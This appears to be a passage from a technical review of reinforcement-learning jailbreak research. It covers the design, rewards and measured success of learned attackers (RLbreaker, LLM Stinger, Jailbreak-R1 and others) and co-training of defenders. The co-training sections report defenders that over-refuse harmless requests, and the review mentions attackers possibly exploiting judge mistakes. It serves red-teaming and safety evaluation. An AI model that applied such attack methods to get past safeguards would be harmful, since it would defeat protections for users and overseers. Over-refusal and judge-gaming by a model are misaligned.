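There are good reasons to prefer GPT-4 as the judge. GPTFuzzer's classifier ignores the question, and keyword matching is especially likely to miss RLbreaker's successes. Some of RLbreaker's templates produce a dialogue in which one character refuses and another answers, so the response contains refusal phrases even when the attack works. Still, the prompt tells GPT-4 to check whether a response promotes harm or gives dangerous instructions, not whether the instructions are correct. As with GPTFuzzer, every extra try also adds another chance of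 a false success.

Chen and colleagues tested the effect of the stopping rule on Llama-2-7B by letting GPT-4 end every attack's search. GPTFuzzer rose from 45.0% to 46.9%, AutoDAN from 45.9% to 48.4%, and GCG from 50.3% to 57.8%. All were still well below RLbreaker's 74.1%, so the stopping rule explains only a small part of the gap on that model. Chen and colleagues didn't repeat the test on Llama-2-70B or Mixtral, where the choice of judge had a large effect.

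### Does the learned choice matter?

RLbreaker and GPTFuzzer also differ in their helper models, stopping rules and ways of restarting, so beating GPTFuzzer doesn't prove that learning which edit to make helps. To isolate the agent's contribution, Chen and colleagues replaced it first with an agent that picks edits at random, and then with Vicuna-13B, prompted to choose an edit based on the history of earlier attempts. They tested both versions on Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5.

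The paper describes "a notable decrease" in the success rate with either replacement, but plots the results without stating the rates. Replacing the similarity reward with keyword matching also lowered the success rate. This is the paper's most important experiment because the claim that a learned choice beats a random one depends on it, but the paper reports no repeated runs or error ranges for it.

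Chen and colleagues say that the random agent needed no training, so they applied it directly to the test questions. But training produces new templates as well as an agent. If the random agent started from the original templates and the trained agent from the improved ones, some of the difference between their results would come from the templates. A fair test would give both agents the same templates and the same number of tries, and they don't say whether theirs did.

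Removing any one of GPTFuzzer's five edits lowered its success rate by only two to six points, which suggests that the edits are fairly interchangeable. A trained agent could still do better by matching edits to templates, but the improvement may be small.

The transfer tests have a similar problem. Chen and colleagues trained the attack on one model and then used both the agent and its templates on another:

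| Trained on | Tested on | RLbreaker | AutoDAN | GPTFuzzer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna-7B | Llama-2-7B | 20.0% | 23.4% | 22.8% |
| Vicuna-7B | Mixtral | 54.9% | 18.1% | 30.3% |
| Llama-2-7B | Vicuna-7B | 75.0% | 18.8% | 33.8% |
| Llama-2-7B | Mixtral | 29.4% | 9.1% | 18.8% |
| Mixtral | Vicuna-7B | 60.9% | 19.1% | 62.2% |
| Mixtral | Llama-2-7B | 26.9% | 23.4% | 15.0% |

RLbreaker came first in four of the six cases, twice by a wide margin. Chen and colleagues attribute the 75.0% to the agent, which they say had to learn more sophisticated policies because Llama-2 has stronger safety alignment. But templates that had worked on Llama-2 would probably do well on Vicuna however the edits were chosen, as AutoDAN's did in its own paper.

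### The 2026 re-test

In *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs* (May 2026), Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues rebuilt the attack and varied its parts one at a time. They tested four small open-weight models: Llama-3.2-1B, Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Tiny-aya-global, a multilingual model with 3 billion parameters. They trained their agent on 20 AdvBench requests, with a very small Qwen2 model as the helper.

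They improved the experimental design by sending the unmodified requests to each model as a control and by running everything with five random seeds, which set the chance elements of a run. The repeated runs let them calculate 95% confidence intervals.

They chose not to use a language model as a judge, citing evidence that such judges become unreliable on the outputs of attacks. Instead, a response counted as a success if its similarity to the reference answer was at least 0.7 and it contained no refusal words. The table gives the success rates with the intervals in brackets:

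| Target model | No attack | Sparse reward | Dense reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 13.8% (1.8–25.6) | 32.4% (26.5–38.2) | 36.8% (35.2–38.4) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.0% (16.3–33.7) | 31.4% (28.8–34.0) | 35.2% (33.8–36.6) |
| Qwen3-4B | 16.3% (3.1–29.4) | 63.1% (57.2–69.0) | 46.4% (44.6–48.2) |
| Tiny-aya-global | 38.8% (28.2–49.3) | 59.2% (54.5–64.0) | 49.4% (47.4–51.3) |

Compared with a control that used no attack, the attack with the better reward raised the success rate by about 47 percentage points on Qwen3, 20 on Tiny-aya and 10 on Llama-3.2-3B. The final rates on Qwen3 and Tiny-aya were similar, at 63.1% and 59.2%, but Tiny-aya's rate was already 38.8% without an attack.

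With each model's better reward, the attack's interval lies above the control's on all four models, though on Llama-3.2-3B the gap is a tenth of a point. With the other reward, the intervals overlap on Llama-3.2-3B (sparse reward) and Tiny-aya (dense reward). Intervals can overlap slightly even when there is a real difference, but the gains in these two cases are uncertain. Intervals calculated from only five runs also tend to be too narrow.

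Most of the uncertainty comes from the control. All four control rates are multiples of 1/80, so they may be based on as few as 80 responses per model. A larger control would have taken little compute, since it needs no training.

The control shows how much the whole attack adds, including its handwritten starting templates, the helper's rewriting and the repeated tries, but not how much of that comes from the agent's learning. Measuring that would take a second control that chose edits at random, and Mohammedalamen and colleagues don't report one. Improvement during training wouldn't prove that the agent had learned either, because the attack adds successful templates to its pool as it goes, which could improve its results even if the agent learned nothing.

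### Are dense rewards and long episodes the main drivers?

Mohammedalamen and colleagues conclude that dense rewards and longer episodes are "the primary driver of jailbreaking success", but their results support this only for the two Llama models.

The clearest differences between the rewards favor the sparse one, which beat the dense one by 17 points on Qwen3 and 10 on Tiny-aya, with intervals that don't overlap. The dense reward led by about four points on each Llama model, but the intervals overlap, and on Llama-3.2-1B a difference of that size could easily be chance. When separate safety classifiers also screened the prompts and responses, the dense reward did better with all four models, which fits the idea that it helps most when successes are rare.

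The researchers offer much the same explanation for the main results. A sparse reward is nearly always zero against a model that usually refuses, so the agent learns little. With an easier model, the agent gets enough successes to learn from, and a dense reward may lead it towards responses that resemble the reference answer without reaching the threshold. This is plausible, but one can't tell in advance from the control rates which models will be easier. Qwen3 was about as resistant to unmodified requests as Llama-3.2-1B, and more resistant than Llama-3.2-3B.

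The two rewards may also differ in more than how often the agent receives them, because the paper gives two different definitions of each. In the main text, the dense reward is the average similarity across the questions. In the appendix, it is the highest similarity on any question, divided by the number of steps in the episode. Suppose one template produces a similarity of 0.9 on one question and 0.4 on the other 19, while another produces 0.75 on all 20. The average favours the second template, which might succeed on every question, but the maximum favours the first, which succeeds on at most one. If the experiments used the maximum, the reward did little to encourage templates that work on many questions, which might explain why the dense reward did badly on Qwen3 and Tiny-aya.

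The appendix defines the sparse reward as the share of questions on which the response reaches the similarity threshold and avoids the refusal words. This is almost exactly the success rate the study reports, so an agent with this reward trains directly on the final score. It's not surprising that the agent did well wherever successes were common enough to learn from.

Episode length also had mixed effects. Mohammedalamen and colleagues compared episodes of 5, 10, 25 and 50 edits. Longer episodes did better on both Llama models, and five edits, RLbreaker's original length, did worst. Five edits did best on Qwen3, while length made almost no difference on Tiny-aya.

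Several other changes had little effect or made the attack worse:

- Replacing PPO with a double deep Q-network, which estimates the future reward from each edit and usually picks the highest, gave similar results.
- Adding five more kinds of edit lowered the success rate. The researchers suggest that the larger choice was harder to learn from the same amount of experience, though the new edits may also have been less useful.
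- A bonus for reaching a similarity threshold didn't help on any model.
- Training on 20 questions worked better than training on 5, but also better than training on all 520.
- Subtracting 1 from the similarity reward, which made it negative, lowered the success rate, most of all on Qwen3.

When every episode has the same number of steps, subtracting a constant from each reward doesn't change which policy is best, because every policy's total falls by the same amount. If the subtraction still hurt performance, the agents were probably some way from the best policy when training ended. Differences between the other settings may then reflect how quickly the agent learned within a limited training budget, and longer training could change their order.

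### Refusals in the reference answers

The success rates in the re-test depend on the reference answers, which again came from a Vicuna model without safety alignment. Mohammedalamen and colleagues mention in a footnote that some of these answers may themselves be refusals, which can inflate the success rates. If the reference answer is a refusal, a refusal from the target model will be highly similar to it. The check for refusal words should catch many of these cases, but not a polite change of subject or a refusal in unusual wording.

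The same problem would raise the control rates, and may be part of the reason that Tiny-aya "complied" with 38.8% of unmodified requests. The gain over the control is therefore probably more reliable than the success rate. The problem can still inflate the gain, though, because an attack that trains on similarity to the reference can learn to produce the kind of refusal that is miscounted as compliance.

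Chen and colleagues had tested a version of this problem by replacing 10% and then 20% of RLbreaker's reference answers with a standard refusal during training. The success rate on Llama-2-7B fell only slightly, from 74.1% to 72.5% and then 71.3%. But GPT-4 did the final scoring in that experiment, so bad references could affect only what the agent learned. In the re-test, they also affect which responses count as successes.

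The one successful attack that Mohammedalamen and colleagues print shows another weakness of the measure. The request was for how to teach children to access and use firearms. Llama-3.2-1B refused it in all five runs without an attack, but after 18 edits it gave an answer of about 800 tokens with a similarity of 0.93. The attack overcame the model's refusal, but much of the answer is ordinary gun-safety advice for parents, such as checking the law, assessing the child's maturity, finding a qualified instructor, storing guns safely and treating every firearm as loaded.

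## Language models trained by reinforcement learning to write attacks

RLbreaker's agent only chooses among five edits, and a separate helper model writes the prompts. Other attacks train the language model that writes the prompts. Each token it writes is an action, and training changes its weights to make successful prompts more likely. This model can find prompts that no fixed list of edits would produce, but it has to learn to choose among far more actions. When Chen and colleagues tried an agent that wrote token by token, it never succeeded. A pretrained language model has a better start because it already writes fluent text, and some of its first attempts usually work.

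### Perez and colleagues' question writer

This approach is older than the jailbreaks covered so far. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) looked for questions that would make a chatbot reply offensively. The chatbot was DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher with a handwritten introduction before the conversation. It had no refusal training, so the questions weren't jailbreaks in the sense used here.

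The attacker was another copy of Gopher. Before fine-tuning, it wrote half a million questions, and a classifier judged that 3.7% of them drew an offensive reply. The researchers fine-tuned the attacker on the successful questions and then applied reinforcement learning, with a higher reward when the classifier rated the reply as more likely to be offensive. The success rate rose above 40%, but 78% of that attacker's questions contained the word "invisible", because it kept repeating one kind of successful question, about what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it.

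Perez and colleagues had expected something like this and included a penalty against it. Later work usually writes the objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where *R* is the reward and the second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the attacker's probabilities have moved from those of the model it started as. A larger β keeps the attacker closer to its original, more varied writing, but also limits how much it can improve. The 40% came with the lightest penalty they tried. With the heaviest, the questions were about as varied, and about as good at drawing offensive replies, as a set written by paid human testers.

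### How GRPO compares attacks

Many newer attackers train with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for teaching models mathematics. It does without PPO's second network, which for a language model is usually about as large as the model itself. The attacker writes a group of attacks on the same request, and the algorithm compares each one with the rest of its group:

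$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r)}{\mathrm{std}(r)}$$

Suppose the attacker writes four attacks and only the third works, so the rewards are 0, 0, 1 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.433, so the advantages are −0.58, −0.58, 1.73 and −0.58. Training makes the third attack more likely and the others less likely, using the same clipping as PPO. Every token in the third attack gets an advantage of 1.73, even if only one phrase made the attack succeed.

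Dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes more weight. A single success in a group of 16 gets an advantage of 3.87, but if half the group succeeds, each success gets an advantage of only 1. A lucky early success can therefore strongly influence what the attacker writes next.

If all four attacks fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the attacker learns nothing about which attack came closest. A group in which everything succeeds is just as uninformative. *DAPO* (2025), a training system for reasoning models, deals with this by drawing extra samples and discarding any problem on which all the answers were right or all were wrong. That can be expensive. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the expected number of attempts needed to get at least one success and one failure is, as *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) shows,

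$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)} - 1$$

The table applies this formula to a few success rates and adds the chance that a group of 16 contains both outcomes:

| Chance that one attack works | Expected attempts for one success and one failure | Groups of 16 that teach something |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 3 | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 10 | 81% |
| 1% | 100 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1.6% |

This makes it hard to learn to attack well-defended targets. If one attack in a thousand works, more than 98% of the groups contribute nothing to training. Attackers need a way to get their first successes, and the next two methods do this differently.

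### LLM Stinger: variations on known suffixes

Jha, Arora and Ganesh (2025), in *LLM STINGER*, started from suffixes that had already worked. Their attacker was a small Gemma model. In each round of training:

1. Gemma received a harmful request from HarmBench and seven published suffixes of the GCG kind, and wrote a new suffix in the same style.
2. The target model answered the request with the new suffix attached.
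3. HarmBench's classifier decided whether the attack had worked.
4. If it hadn't, a program compared the suffix with the earlier successful ones, token by token, and penalised large departures from them.
5. PPO updated Gemma's weights.

The comparison in step 4 is a dense reward, so Gemma could learn even from a failed attack. It also discouraged Gemma from trying very different attacks.

These are the success rates on HarmBench's 159 standard test requests, which Gemma had not trained on:

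| Target model | LLM Stinger | Best of the 15 compared attacks | Request with no attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 89.3% | 32.1% (GCG) | 0.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | 93.1% | 89.9% (GCG) | 20.1% |
| Gemma-2B-it | 99.4% | not tested | not tested |

The paper's headline gain of 57.2 percentage points is the difference between LLM Stinger and GCG on Llama-2. On Vicuna, the difference is three points.

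The Llama-2 comparison with GCG isn't like for like. Jha and colleagues saved 38 suffixes that had worked during training, and counted a test request as a success if Gemma's new suffix or any of the 38 worked, whereas GCG produces one suffix for each request. If each saved suffix worked on only 6% of requests, and their successes were independent, at least one of the 38 would work on about 90%. In practice the successes would overlap, so the average suffix probably did better than 6%, but the paper doesn't give a rate for a single suffix. It also doesn't test an untrained Gemma that varies the seven published suffixes and gets the same number of tries, so it's unclear how much of the 89.3% came from reinforcement learning.

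HarmBench's classifier both supplied the reward and judged the final results, so Gemma might have learned to exploit the classifier's mistakes. Jha and colleagues say they checked the target models' outputs by hand to rule this out, but they don't say how many they checked or rejected.

The 99.4% success rate on Gemma-2B-it is even harder to interpret, because there is no comparison with another attack or with the plain requests, and because the same model was trained as the attacker. The attack may be very strong, or this 2-billion-parameter model may be very easy to jailbreak.

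### Jailbreak-R1: practice on weakened targets

Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Jailbreak-R1*, wanted readable attacks that differed from one another. Their attacker, built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, first writes out a plan and then the attack. They trained it in three stages:

1. *Cold start.* The attacker learned by imitation from 2,000 jailbreaks, each with an explanation of the thinking behind it.
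2. *Warm-up.* GRPO rewarded attacks that kept to the original request and differed from the rest of their group. The target model played no part yet.
3. *Enhanced jailbreak.* GRPO rewarded attacks that worked, with a bonus for being different. Failed attacks earned nothing.

In the last stage, the attacker trained against weakened copies of the target, starting with the weakest. Guo and colleagues made these copies by fine-tuning the target on 100 harmful questions with harmful answers, for three, two or one passes through the data. When they skipped the copies and trained the attacker directly against the original target, rewards were too rare to rise steadily, as the table above would suggest.

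When every attack in a group works, the bonus for difference also keeps their rewards from being identical, so training still favors the unusual ones.

They tested the attacker on four open-weight and four closed models, using HarmBench requests and HarmBench's classifier as the judge. Their diversity score combines overlap in wording with similarity in meaning, and a higher score means more varied attacks. The table shows the open-weight models, with the success rate first and the diversity score second. Jailbreak-R1-Zero is the version without the cold start, and AutoDAN-Turbo is an attack that builds up a library of strategies:

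| Target model | Jailbreak-R1 | Jailbreak-R1-Zero | AutoDAN-Turbo |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 65.5% / 0.970 | 53.0% / 0.862 | 45.5% / 0.917 |
| Llama-3-8B | 58.5% / 0.956 | 42.0% / 0.882 | 34.5% / 0.921 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 87.5% / 0.974 | 76.0% / 0.861 | 82.5% / 0.928 |
| Vicuna-7B | 89.5% / 0.968 | 91.5% / 0.871 | 88.5% / 0.921 |

On the closed models, Jailbreak-R1's success rate ranged from 36% on Claude 3.5 to 76.5% on GPT-3.5.

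Without the cold start, the attacker produced less varied attacks on every model, even with the same diversity bonus. Guo and colleagues conclude that an attacker with no prior knowledge of jailbreaks tends to settle on whatever it finds first. As with AutoDAN and GPTFuzzer, much of the variety came from examples that people had collected, and the search built on them.

The success rates may be somewhat high, because the roughly 7,000 requests the researchers collected for training included 397 from HarmBench, and they don't say that they removed the ones used for testing.

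*CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) re-tested Jailbreak-R1 on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Jailbreak-R1 succeeded on 21.4% of HarmBench requests with one try and 62.9% with ten. Its attacks were also less diverse than AutoDAN-Turbo's, whereas the original paper had found them more diverse.

The likely reason is how they measured diversity. Embeddings mostly capture the topic of a prompt. In one of their tests, two attacks on the same request with different strategies had an average similarity of 0.65, while two attacks on different requests with the same strategy averaged 0.35. An attacker that pastes every request into the same story could therefore look varied just because the requests differ. Song and colleagues removed the part of each embedding that identifies the request before comparing attacks. When they left it in and compared attacks across all requests, Jailbreak-R1 again scored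 as more diverse than AutoDAN-Turbo.

### A general-purpose attacker built on Qwen3-8B

In April 2026, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues at NVIDIA tried to train an attacker that could handle goals it had not been trained on (*Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*). They took 21 goals from garak, an open-source program for finding weaknesses in language models, and used 15 for training, including insults, threats, slurs and sexual content. The six they held back were mostly about code, such as writing malware or importing software packages that don't exist.

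For each goal, a much larger Qwen3 model wrote specific examples, ways to disguise the request, and a rubric for judging the response. Combining the examples and disguises produced over 36,000 training prompts, each giving the attacker a specific aim and a way to hide it. Qwen3-8B wrote attacks from these prompts and was trained with GRPO. An attack received a reward of 1 if a judge model using the rubric found that it had worked and 0 if it hadn't. An output too badly formatted to contain an attack received −0.2.

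| Goals | Judge | Untrained Qwen3-8B | Best trained version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 used in training | The larger Qwen3 model, with its own rubrics | 33.9% | 85.0% |
| 6 held back | garak's detectors, mostly fixed rules | 20.9% | 29.4% |

Training added 51 points to the best attacker's success rate on the practised goals and 8.5 points on the new ones. This attacker was the best on the practised goals, but another version, trained against Qwen3-8B, did better on the new ones, reaching 37.8%. The attacker that does best in training therefore doesn't necessarily generalise best. For some new goals, success peaked before training ended, which Padmakumar and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting.

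The drop from 85% to 29% doesn't measure generalisation alone, because the judge changed along with the goals. The detectors look for particular patterns and can miss an attack that achieves the goal in another way. Both the trained and untrained attackers scored zero on some of the new goals, because the larger Qwen3 model had altered those goals so much that the attacks no longer aimed at what the detector was looking for. Inventing a software package also differs from answering a harmful request, because a model can invent one by mistake, with no refusal to overcome.

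Still, the untrained attacker is a good control that LLM Stinger lacks. The untrained attacker received the same detailed prompts as the trained one, so the difference between them on either set of goals shows what training added. The main uncertainty is that all the results come from single runs.

Reinforcement learning did not by itself make the attacks more diverse. On average, the untrained model's successful attacks were slightly more varied than those of the best trained versions, although among the trained versions, the more successful ones were also more varied. Padmakumar and colleagues then added a reward for diversity. In one set-up it increased both variety and success on the new goals, but in another, training collapsed and the attacker hardly ever succeeded. The reward was higher for attacks that differed from the untrained model's, whether or not they differed from each other,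 so an attacker could earn it by moving to a single new pattern.

### Why training narrows the attacks

*Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models* (Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) attributes the narrowing to an objective that does not reward variety. The attacker earns the highest average reward by always using the best pattern it knows. If two patterns work equally well, any mixture of them earns the same, so the attacker gets no extra reward for returning to a pattern that has fallen out of use by chance.

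Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, recorded this happening. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and the target was Phi-4-mini, a small open-weight model from Microsoft. In each round the attacker wrote 16 attacks on each of 96 requests and learned from them by GRPO, with success as the only reward. In the run described here, the target stayed the same throughout, so the attacker can't have narrowed because the target learned to block its other attacks. Diversity is the average distance between the embeddings of attacks on the same request, divided by its value before training:

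| | Before training | After 12 updates | After 24 updates |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks that worked | 4.3% | 61.1% | 67.3% |
| Requests with a success in eight tries | 23.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Diversity | 1 | 0.50 | 0.52 |

In the last four rounds, between 80% and 92% of the training attacks began with the same four words. These attacks worked about 60% of the time, and the others worked 47% of the time. That 13-point difference was enough that the attacker largely stopped writing the others, even though they worked almost as well.

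Tava describes two parts to the narrowing. Some attacks worked better than others from the start, and the successful ones were more alike than the whole set even in the first round. The reward then seems to have made attacks of that kind more common, which gave the next round more of them to reward. Tava calls this the most likely explanation but says it is unproven, because no run changed the reward to test it. GRPO gives heavy weight to groups with a single success, and these groups supplied between 45% and 66% of the positive advantage in the first three updates of three earlier runs. Their share later fell below 8% while the narrowing continued, so they can't be the whole cause.

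Measuring overlap in wording would have missed the fall in diversity, because attacks on the same request shared very few three-word sequences and that hardly changed during training. The attacker was expressing much the same idea in different words. Longer attacks account for a little of the fall: after correcting for length, diversity is 0.57 instead of 0.52. These results come from one run with one embedding model, and Tava's runs differed a lot in the early rounds, so the exact figures and timing may not repeat.

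### Attempts to keep attacks varied

The KL penalty is the oldest way to make an attacker's prompts more varied, but it somewhat lowers the success rate. Hong and colleagues added an entropy bonus, which rewards the attacker for being unpredictable, and a novelty reward for prompts unlike any it had written before. The novelty reward is needed because an attacker could be unpredictable while choosing at random from the same five prompts. With both rewards, the attacker drew toxic responses at least as often as one trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and its prompts were much more varied.

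In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI had a language model write many specific goals, each with its own test for success. The attacks looked diverse by the usual measures, but when the researchers read them, they found the same few tactics applied to different goals. They then had the attacker write a series of attacks while it could see its earlier ones, and rewarded it for success and for changing its style or tactic. The resulting attacks were considerably more varied than those from earlier methods.

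Methods that work on individual tokens seem to be the least useful for making attacks more diverse. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) describes a GRPO attacker that settled on a narrow set of framings. Several published fixes that keep a model's choice of tokens unpredictable failed to diversify its attacks. One stabilised the token choices but left the dominant strategy unchanged, and an adjustable entropy bonus helped only slightly. This fits Tava's finding about wording. One idea can be phrased in so many ways that an attacker can vary its words freely without changing its approach.

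Song and colleagues trained CoFiBreak, a multi-turn attacker that spreads a request over several messages, with a reward for varied strategies. A judge labels the strategies in each conversation, and the attacker earns more for those that few other conversations in the same group used. A second reward discourages reuse of the same characters and formats. An attack can earn either reward only if its success score passes a threshold. When the researchers lowered that threshold to zero in a small test, diversity rose but the success rate on the first try fell from 66.7% to 41.3%. SEMA, a similar multi-turn attacker trained on success alone, nearly matched CoFiBreak's success rate on Llama-3.1-8B, with about half the diversity. In equal numbers of successful attacks on three closed models, CoFiBreak used 1.6 to 2 times as many distinct strategies as SEMA.

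### What a success rate leaves out

A success rate doesn't measure how many different weaknesses the attacks found. In Tava's run, the success rate with eight tries reached 100% and stayed there, while the attacks became half as varied. Judged by that rate alone, the testing would have seemed to become more thorough.

Song and colleagues' results show how little the two measures have to do with each other on an easy target. These are success rates with ten tries on AdvBench, for four attackers that wrote their attacks without any feedback from the closed models:

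| Attacker | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5-mini | Diversity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ADV-LLM | 93.8% | 1.9% | 0.8% | 0.004 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 72.7% | 11.3% | 2.1% | 0.193 |
| SEMA | 97.1% | 24.4% | 26.9% | 0.174 |
| CoFiBreak | 98.8% | 71.0% | 20.0% | 0.363 |

Three of the attackers have almost the same success rate on Llama, though ADV-LLM's attacks are nearly identical to each other once the request is removed. Their success rates differ widely on the closed models. Diversity doesn't fully explain these differences, since SEMA did better than Jailbreak-R1 on both closed models with slightly less diverse attacks, and it also beat CoFiBreak on GPT-5-mini. CoFiBreak trained on 80% of the AdvBench requests, so its results on AdvBench may overstate how well it works.

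Part of the explanation is that different strategies work on different models. When Song and colleagues sorted CoFiBreak's successes by strategy, the most common was fictional framing on GPT-5-mini and asking for instructions one step at a time on Claude Opus 4.6. An attacker that had converged on one of these strategies would succeed often against one model and rarely against the other.

A low success rate from a narrow attacker is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. On HarmBench, Jailbreak-R1 failed on every request to GPT-5-mini, even with ten tries for each. With the same requests and number of tries, CoFiBreak succeeded 35.2% of the time. Crescendo, in which an attacker with no special training gradually escalates a conversation, succeeded 18.2% of the time.

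## Training models against learned attackers

An attacker trained by reinforcement learning can write thousands of successful jailbreaks, and a developer can use them to train the target model to refuse. If the developer does this only once, a new attacker can look for other weaknesses. Several groups have therefore trained the attacker and the target model, known as the defender, together. They call this co-training.

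### Co-training step by step

Wen, He and colleagues (2026), in *MAGIC*, describe a typical procedure:

1. *Prepare the attacker.* An ordinary chat model often refuses to write attacks, so it first learns by imitation from examples of disguised requests.
2. *Train the defender.* The attacker stays fixed and rewrites a request. The defender writes a group of responses, and GRPO makes the better ones more likely.
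3. *Train the attacker.* The defender stays fixed. The attacker rewrites one request in several ways, and GRPO favours the versions that drew the worst responses.
4. *Repeat* from step 2.

Half of the requests are harmless. Without them, the defender could get the maximum reward by refusing everything. The attacker rewrites these too and gets a reward if the defender refuses them.

The defender's reward has two parts, one for giving a safe response and one for refusing only when it should. If each part is worth one point, gained or lost, the totals are:

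| Request | Defender answers | Defender refuses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | −2 | +2 |
| Harmless | +2 | 0 |

Refusing a harmless request scores 0 because the refusal is still safe. An attacker may disguise a request so well that the defender can only estimate the probability *p* that it is harmful. Refusing then scores 2*p* on average and answering scores 2 − 4*p*, so refusing is better whenever *p* is above one third. With these weights, even a defender that has learned its task perfectly will refuse some harmless requests, and it will refuse more of them if the attacker makes harmful and harmless requests harder to tell apart.

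Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, point out that an attacker rewarded for any bad response can win by making the defender write gibberish. Their method, AdvGame, instead rewards the attacker for getting the defender to answer a harmful request or refuse a harmless one. A judge also checks that the rewritten request keeps its original meaning.

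AdvGame and MAGIC use separate models for the attacker and the defender. Self-RedTeam, the method in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), uses one model for both roles. This saves memory, but Paulus and colleagues object that a model able to write harmful attacks when prompted is bound to be unsafe as a defender.

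### A guarantee at equilibrium

Self-RedTeam comes with a theorem. Let *r* be the judge's score for a response *y* to a prompt *x*, negative if the response is unsafe and zero for a plain refusal. The attacker tries to lower the average score and the defender tries to raise it:

$$\min_{\pi_A}\ \max_{\pi_D}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \pi_A,\; y \sim \pi_D(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x, y)\big]$$

At a Nash equilibrium, neither side can do better by changing only its own policy. The defender could score at least zero by refusing everything, so its average score at equilibrium must also be at least zero. If some prompt gave the defender an average below zero, the attacker would do better by switching to it. No such prompt can exist, so the defender is safe against every prompt.

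The theorem offers only a limited guarantee of safety, because "safe" means whatever the judge scores as safe, and a model that refused everything would qualify. The theorem also assumes that the attacker can switch to any prompt that works, but Tava's attacker settled on one opening for most of its attacks. A defender can therefore stop losing to such an attacker and still be far from equilibrium.

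### Before and after co-training

*Learning to Attack and Defend*, a Microsoft paper from June 2026, reports the effects of co-training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct against attackers with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters. The researchers used harmful requests from AdvBench and switched between attacker and defender every ten steps. GPT-4.1 supplied the scores.

The attacker's reward combined two scores: how fully the defender's response met the harmful request, and whether the attack kept to the request, followed its assigned strategy and made sense. The defender's reward was 1 minus the first score on harmful requests and a helpfulness score on harmless ones. The researchers normalised each score separately before combining them, because otherwise a score that varies a lot outweighs one that varies little. They also closed some loopholes. For example, the defender received no reward if it replied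 to an English request largely in a non-Latin script, because such a reply might have confused the judge.

They trained the attacker alone before co-training began. Without this head start, the defender tended to dominate, since weak attacks are easy to deflect.

The first four rows of the table give attack success rates on published sets of jailbreak prompts, which the co-trained attacker did not write. The last two give the share of harmless requests that the model refused:

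| Test | Before | After training against 7B attacker | After training against 14B attacker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HarmBench | 18.8% | 8.1% | 4.7% |
| WildJailbreak | 85.9% | 31.7% | 21.2% |
| DAN prompts | 39.3% | 25.7% | 24.0% |
| WildGuardTest | 23.7% | 2.0% | 1.7% |
| Harmless WildJailbreak requests refused | 0.8% | 4.4% | 11.2% |
| Harmless XSTest requests refused | 4.4% | 4.4% | 6.4% |

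Co-training clearly made the model safer on all four sets, and the stronger attacker produced the safer defender. But that defender refused 14 times as many of the harmless WildJailbreak requests as the original model did. These requests resemble harmful ones, so the refusal rate for everyday questions is probably much lower. Scores on general knowledge and reasoning hardly changed.

The smallest improvement was on the DAN prompts, the family of handwritten jailbreaks that AutoDAN starts from. The researchers suggest this may be because their attacker used a narrow range of framings.

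The paper also compares its defenders with those from AdvGame and Self-RedTeam, but it copies the figures for those two from Paulus and colleagues, who used a different judge. Attacks on the original Qwen model succeed 18.8% of the time on HarmBench in one paper and 31.6% in the other. The same problem affects the 7B-trained Microsoft defender's apparent advantage on XSTest, where it answers 95.6% of harmless requests and AdvGame's defender answers 81.2%. The original model answered 95.6% in the Microsoft paper and 82.4% in the other, so both training methods left this rate almost unchanged.

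### Attacks that adapt to the defender

A published set of jailbreaks can't respond to changes in the model. Paulus and colleagues therefore also ran live attacks against their finished defenders, using HarmBench requests. TAP is a relative of PAIR that explores several lines of attack at once:

| Attack | Qwen2.5-7B before | After AdvGame | Llama-3.1-8B before | After AdvGame |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
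| PAIR | 45.0% | 7.2% | 42.5% | 9.1% |
| TAP | 48.8% | 10.0% | 49.0% | 12.8% |
| GCG | 61.6% | 25.3% | 42.8% | 24.4% |
| AdvGame's own attacker, ten tries | 55.6% | 11.3% | 34.4% | 9.7% |

The defending models were trained only against readable prompts, and they resisted PAIR and TAP about as well as they resisted the attacker used in training. GCG's unreadable suffixes succeeded more often than these attacks, but much less often than before the training.

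Llama answered 98.8% of the harmless WildJailbreak requests before this training and only 69.9% afterwards, a large loss that Paulus and colleagues describe as slight. It answered slightly more than before on XSTest, whose harmless questions are mostly plain ones with alarming words in them. We would expect this pattern from the reward calculation above, since the defender's incentive to refuse is strongest when a request looks disguised.

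Other ways of hardening a model can make it refuse far more harmless questions. LLM-LAT, a rival method tested in the Self-RedTeam paper, almost eliminated harmful responses from Llama-3.1-8B, but it also reduced the share of harmless XSTest questions that the model answered from 92.4% to 0.4%. After Self-RedTeam training, the model still answered about 95%.

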